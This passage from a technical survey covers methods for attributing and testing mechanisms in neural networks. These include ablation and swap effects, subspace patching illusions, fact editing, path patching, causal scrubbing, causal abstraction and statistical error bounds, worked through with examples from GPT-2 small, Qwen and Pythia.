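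Mueller also notes, following Halpern, that dependence does carry through a chain from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ if $A$ can produce every value that $B$ can take and every causal path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. Single heads and neurons will rarely meet the second condition, because the residual stream carries information around them.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles many of these cases. In Halpern's later version, a variable's value is a cause of an outcome if changing it while holding some set of other variables at their actual values would change the outcome. If no variable passes this test alone, a smallest group that passes it together is the cause.

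Applying this definition to an activation comes close to measuring a direct effect, so any component with a non-zero direct effect is an actual cause of the output's exact value. In the toy models of self-repair and erasure, $x$ is a cause because it has a direct effect, even though its total effect is zero. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a component that supplied the output from one whose contribution a later component had already cancelled.

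Chockler and Halpern added responsibility, a measure of the degree to which a variable causes an outcome. It equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that variable. Each input has a responsibility of 1 in the AND gate and 1/2 in the OR gate. In $y = a \cdot \max(b,c)$, $a$ scores 1 and $b$ and $c$ each score 1/2, so the measure detects $b$ and $c$, which noising and denoising both miss.

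Calculating $k$ requires a search over sets of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a change in the outcome. If any change in the logit difference counts, nearly every head has full responsibility, because almost any ablation changes the logits slightly. If the outcome changes only when the model ranks a different name higher, the search may have to cover much larger sets. After Gong and colleagues ablated all three name movers and all eight backups, GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher on 71% of prompts.

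## When does a large effect reveal a mechanism?

Suppose that overwriting the output of attention layer 18 lowers the logit of "baseball" by 4 points on the Wagner prompt. People use results like this to support three different claims:

- The logit depends on this activation, on this prompt and relative to this reference value.
- The activation carries particular information, such as which sport Wagner played.
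- The layer performs a particular step, such as retrieving the sport from the player's name.

The ablation establishes only that the output depends on the component. For example, a network could have three components. The first retrieves the sport and outputs $r$, which is 4 for baseball players and 0 for everyone else. The second copies this value, so $s = r$. The third outputs $g = 1$ on every prompt. If the logit of "baseball" is $gs$, zeroing any one of the three lowers it from 4 to 0 on the Wagner prompt. But only the first component retrieves anything, and the third carries no information about the sport because its output never changes.

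### When every task needs the component

The component that outputs $g$ could be a general precondition, meaning that the network needs it for many tasks unrelated to sport. Researchers check for this by ablating the component on such tasks.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, made this check part of the search for important heads. The experiment zeroed attention heads at every token position in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a further control. If $D_f$ is the drop in the log probability of the right answer on prompts of type $f$, a head's selectivity for type $t$ is

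$$D_t - \max_{f \neq t} D_f.$$

For one set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the drop was 1.875 on clock-time prompts and at most 0.486 on the others. The ablation therefore reduced the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value on a typical clock-time prompt, while on a typical prompt of any other type it stayed at or above about 62%. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, 13 had a cleanly selective set of five heads.

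If the ablation harms performance on unrelated tasks just as much, the claim that the component has a specific role fails. Even if it harms them less, the role may be broader than it looks, because the control covers only the tasks the researchers chose. Quirke's search identified head 12 of layer 23 in Qwen as the main head for arithmetic. Further tests with generated text showed that the damage to exact answers was not specific to arithmetic, so the head seems to support producing answers more generally.

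The size of an effect also depends on how much is removed. Removing any directions reduces the model's capacity somewhat, so *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) pairs every removal of a set of directions with the removal of equally many random directions. If the random removal does as much damage, the effect is not specific to the chosen directions.

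A component can have opposite roles in different tasks, so a label based on one task can be wrong for another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head in layer 11 that pushes against the right answer when a model has to follow a rule. But zeroing the same head on a vocabulary task lowers the logit of the correct antonym, so the head supports the right answer there.

### What does the activation carry?

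We have already seen that zeroing a constant component can have a large effect while swapping its output between prompts has none. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use this difference to separate components that carry content from components whose absence disrupts the computation. With $Y$ as the logit difference, they calculate for each component

$$\delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

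A positive $\delta$ means that replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt does more damage than zeroing it. Suppose a component adds $c$ to $Y$, where $c$ has mean $m$ and variance $V$ across prompts. Swapping in its output from an independent prompt gives an average squared change in $Y$ of $2V$, while zeroing it gives $V + m^2$. So $\delta$ is positive exactly when $V > m^2$, that is, when the standard deviation of $c$ is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

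On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, the first MLP had the largest swap effect of all 24 attention and MLP layers at the final position, although it ranked ninth under zero ablation. After "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model ranks "Yahoo" first, but replacing the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" dropped "Yahoo" to 95th. On average, swapping produced a squared change 2.31 times as large as zeroing did. The ratio can't exceed 2 in the additive case, so some of the damage probably comes from how later layers respond to the wrong content.

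Guo and colleagues varied the source of the swapped activation to find out what information the first MLP carries. The normalised swap effect was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation. It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. For attention layer 9 (counting from zero), sharing the subject mattered more, reducing the effect from 0.067 to 0.014.

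They conclude that the first MLP carries information about the relation. That may be too specific, because only one attention layer comes before this MLP, and prompts with the same relation often end in the same words. The MLP might carry little more than final words such as "by" or "in". Swapping its activations between prompts with different relations but the same last few words would help settle this. If the effect nearly disappeared, their conclusion would be wrong.

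A large swap effect also doesn't mean that the network needed the component. Suppose the sign of a score decides the answer, and the score is the sum of two components' contributions. Each component contributes 3 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, so the score on B is −2. Swapping in either component's value from A raises this to +2 and flips the answer, but zeroing either one raises it only to −1. The effects differ because swapping measures the difference between a component's values on the two prompts, while zeroing measures its value on B alone. This happens without self-repair, since neither component responds to the other. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that neither the swap effect nor the zeroing effect bounds the other in an additive model.

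Quirke ran a stricter test of what heads carry, using the most important head in the clock-time set, which is in Qwen's first layer. A simple classifier could decode task information from the selected heads, and restoring this head's own activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the ablation damage. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt about adding times into a matching prompt about subtracting them. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model's answer should have moved towards the sum.

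The log probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, when the copied activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head's activation seems to have transferred general context rather than the operation. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that had readable task information and whose prompt activations repaired most of the damage. None of them cleanly transferred a computation.

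The transfer test may be too demanding, though. As a check on the method, Quirke added a vector known to carry a task to prompts that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The target prompts in the head experiments always contained a competing instruction, so, as Quirke also notes, a failed transfer doesn't prove that a head carried no operation.

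### Patches that use a dormant route

Information may also occupy only some directions within a component's activation. Researchers can look for such a direction by training it, so that patching along it changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

$$h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)^\top v\big)\,v,$$

which replaces the part of the activation along $v$ and keeps the rest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work through a route that is inactive in normal runs.

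Their small example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden values:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Without patching, the output is always $x$, which reaches it through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ would affect the output but is always 0. If the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the patch adds $(2,2,0)$, so the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

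The direction combines the variation of $h_1$ with the influence of $h_2$, a combination the clean network never uses. It appears to carry $x$ because patching the direction gives the same output as patching $h_3$ would. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full gives $(5,0,1)$, which leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the "John and Mary" sentences. They trained directions to encode the order of the two names, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

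| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

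The MLP as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task, yet changing its neurons' activations along one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference. Many such directions can exist because the MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks represent information. Natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have an ignored part too. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes this part and repeats the patch, would reject even $h_3$ in the small example. They calculate that removing the ignored part gives an output of 1.8 instead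 of 5.

That calculation depends on the length of the vector. Removing the ignored part of $h_3$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Rescaling it to that length changes the hidden values to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network can affect the output, and both vectors reduce to that direction. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this example. It does separate them in GPT-2 small, where the MLP direction loses most of its effect and the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of it.

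Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so shifting the logit difference by half is a large effect for one of them. Both sides accept that the layer-8 MLP is not where the model stores the order of the names, but they disagree about whether the experiment suggests that it is. Someone who looks only at logit effects could easily be misled into thinking so, but probably wouldn't be if they counted flipped answers.

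Patching the whole component is an easy way to detect the problem. If one direction has a large effect but the whole component has none, the rest of the activation must normally offset that direction's effect, which casts doubt on the claim that the component supplies the information to the output.

### Is a place with a large effect the best place to edit?

Meng and colleagues located facts in GPT-2 XL by restoring activations, then changed individual facts by editing the weights of an MLP. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that this kind of edit works whether or not the edited weights contain the fact. If so, the success of the edits does not confirm the location, although it seemed to.

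Simple algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose an MLP's output matrix $W$ receives the activation $k$ when the model reads a certain name, and adding a vector $d$ to the MLP's output would produce the new answer. The edit

$$W' = W + \frac{d\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

gives $W'k = Wk + d$, exactly as intended. It requires only that later layers respond to $d$, and that other names produce activations different enough from $k$ to avoid side effects. The old matrix $W$ could have had nothing to do with the fact.

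Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix, so an edit can also succeed by opening a dormant route. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in this experiment came from a single pair of facts, so it may only return the other fact's answer and would probably not generalise. That is a good reason not to treat the direction as the model's own mechanism, but it fits the point about editing, because an edit that targets one fact can succeed in the same shallow way. Makelov and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which editing one fact often failed to change others that logically depend on it.

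More recent evidence shows that readable information can be hard to edit as well. Quirke found a direction in Qwen that clearly distinguishes plus from minus in expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding it while the model generated an answer never produced the other operation's result, in 32 attempts to change plus to minus and 32 to change minus to plus. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 10.9% for each change, though one of the two barely affected the output and so gives weaker evidence. Researchers who know where information is still have to find out where to edit it, which they can do only by making the edit and testing it on rephrased prompts and related facts.

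### Effects that do not improve predictions

A large effect isn't necessarily useful to the network, contrary to what has been assumed so far. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study on the Transformer Circuits site, gives a clear example, although it concerns weights instead of activations.

The study rewrites a one-layer transformer in terms of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the link between two interpretable units, such as an input token and an output logit, calculated by multiplying all the matrices between them. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. These can't all be set independently, because the residual stream connects thousands of tokens and features through only 256 dimensions.

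When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it must predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The study calls such weights interference.

The study separates two properties that a logit effect combines, effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities. The study estimates this as half the probability-weighted variance of the weight's contributions to the logits, using the same variance measure that Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads. A weight that contributes 1 to the logit of a single token has an estimated effectiveness of 0.105 if the token's probability is 30%, but only about 0.0000005 if it is one in a million. Helpfulness is the average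 rise in the model's prediction loss after removing the weight, and is negative for a harmful weight.

The link to "utions" is large, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the best links from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Across the model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but some of the fairly effective ones were harmful, so a weight can have a real effect on the probabilities without being useful.

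The same two checks are possible for an activation. If ablating a component moves a logit but never raises the loss on ordinary text, the component probably doesn't have the function that the logit effect suggests. This check needs varied text, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small looks harmful on the "John and Mary" sentences, yet it improves predictions on ordinary text. How often whole heads or layers act as interference is unknown, since the study looked at individual weights in one very small model.

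### Testing a proposed route or hypothesis

Path patching isolates one of the routes that an ablation effect combines. To test whether component $A$ acts through a later component $B$, a researcher computes what $B$ would output if only the contribution from $A$ changed, and inserts that output for $B$ while $A$ keeps its clean value everywhere else:

$$\tilde b = B(z - a + \tilde a), \qquad \text{path effect} = Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(B = \tilde b)) - Y(x).$$

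Here $z$ is the residual stream that $B$ reads. If the proposed mechanism runs from $A$ through $B$ but the path effect is near zero, the proposal is wrong, unless something after $B$ compensates. We can check for compensation by freezing the later components.

Guo and colleagues tested a route by blocking it. They swapped the first MLP's output while holding the late attention and MLP outputs at their clean values. This removed 82% of the squared change in the logit difference, which rules out the simple explanation that the first MLP's output travels straight through the residual stream to the logits. If blocking the late layers had made no difference, the result would instead have ruled out the claim that those layers process the content.

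Path patching tests connections, but a hypothesis usually also includes what information passes along them. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests this information. As part of the hypothesis, the researcher specifies which features of the prompt matter to each component's output. The researcher then replaces that output with the same component's output on a random prompt that has the same features. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same.

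One claim about GPT-2 small is that certain heads signal only whether the repeated name came first or second. A researcher could test this by replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on any sentence that has the repeated name in the same place, whatever the names are. A large drop in the logit difference would refute the claim, because something else in the original outputs must matter. Good performance is weaker evidence, since a vague hypothesis can pass easily. For example, the claim that a head depends on the entire prompt can't fail, because it allows no replacements.

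Causal abstraction goes further and compares the network with a complete algorithm. An alignment map links the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations. The researcher makes matching changes in both and checks whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

For example, suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the correct output is "false". Now suppose the researcher replaces the network's supposed left-pair variable with its value from an input whose left pair doesn't match. The algorithm's output would change to "true". If the network still outputs "false", it doesn't use that variable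 as the algorithm does, at least under that alignment map.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The last qualification turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by real inputs, which is the kind that researchers normally test. It rests on five assumptions:

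- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table with a separate entry for each activation. The entries can be chosen so that changing a supposed variable always leads to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test even though the map does the computation that the algorithm describes.

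Sutter and colleagues also trained complex maps. With a small network for the matching-pairs task, the best map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even when the network's weights were random. On the "John and Mary" task, maps for randomly initialised Pythia models reached 100%. The two smallest Pythia models never learn this task, but the maps still aligned them with an algorithm for it. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a network that solves the task.

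In the experiments, no type of map worked for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the alignment, because the information does seem to be in the network. So the power of the map can explain a low score as well as a high one.

One defence is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. On the "John and Mary" task, these came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained Pythia model, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of map as part of a wider question about which interventions count as evidence for an algorithm, and says that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence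 that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss real mechanisms.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some of them imitate a variable in the algorithm by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less flexible, but they failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

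Another defence is that the theorem only proves that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues agree that it involves extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. Wu and colleagues had already insisted that researchers train alignments on many examples and test them on others. This is good practice, but it doesn't fully address the experimental results, because Sutter and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out examples. Those examples were of the same kind as the training data, so tests on different kinds of prompts would be more demanding.

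Even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, because several algorithms can fit one circuit and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

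The test can refute a mechanism only if researchers fix the type of map in advance and run the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the random copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

### Held-out prompts and error bounds

A refutation also requires knowing how far a measured score could be from the true one. Asiaee provides bounds that hold even if the researcher checks the results after every run and stops at will. For a score between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

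$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

of the observed average for every number of draws $n$ at once, with confidence $1-\delta$. The allowed error $\delta_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, so that the errors over all possible stopping points add up to $\delta$. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,200 draws instead of the 738 that are enough when the number is fixed beforehand. Asiaee's more efficient method, which adapts to the variance of the scores, cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments.

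Suppose someone claims that an algorithm agrees with a network on at least 90% of interventions. If the observed agreement is 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the upper limit is 85% and the claim is false for that population of prompts and interventions. A lower limit above 90% would support the claim.

Reweighting also works with these bounds when researchers search for failures. If they draw half of the interventions from the original distribution and half from where failures seem likely, no weight exceeds 2, so a few unusual draws can't dominate the estimate.

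The choice of interventions still determines how hard the test is. In one of Asiaee's examples, each variable of the algorithm has the same chance of being swapped. With four variables and a 10% chance for each, about 66% of the tests would swap none of them, compared with about 6% at a 50% chance. A very high score at 10% might mean little more than that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

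The bounds cover only sampling error. With a complex enough alignment map, a randomly initialised network could pass the same test with the same confidence.
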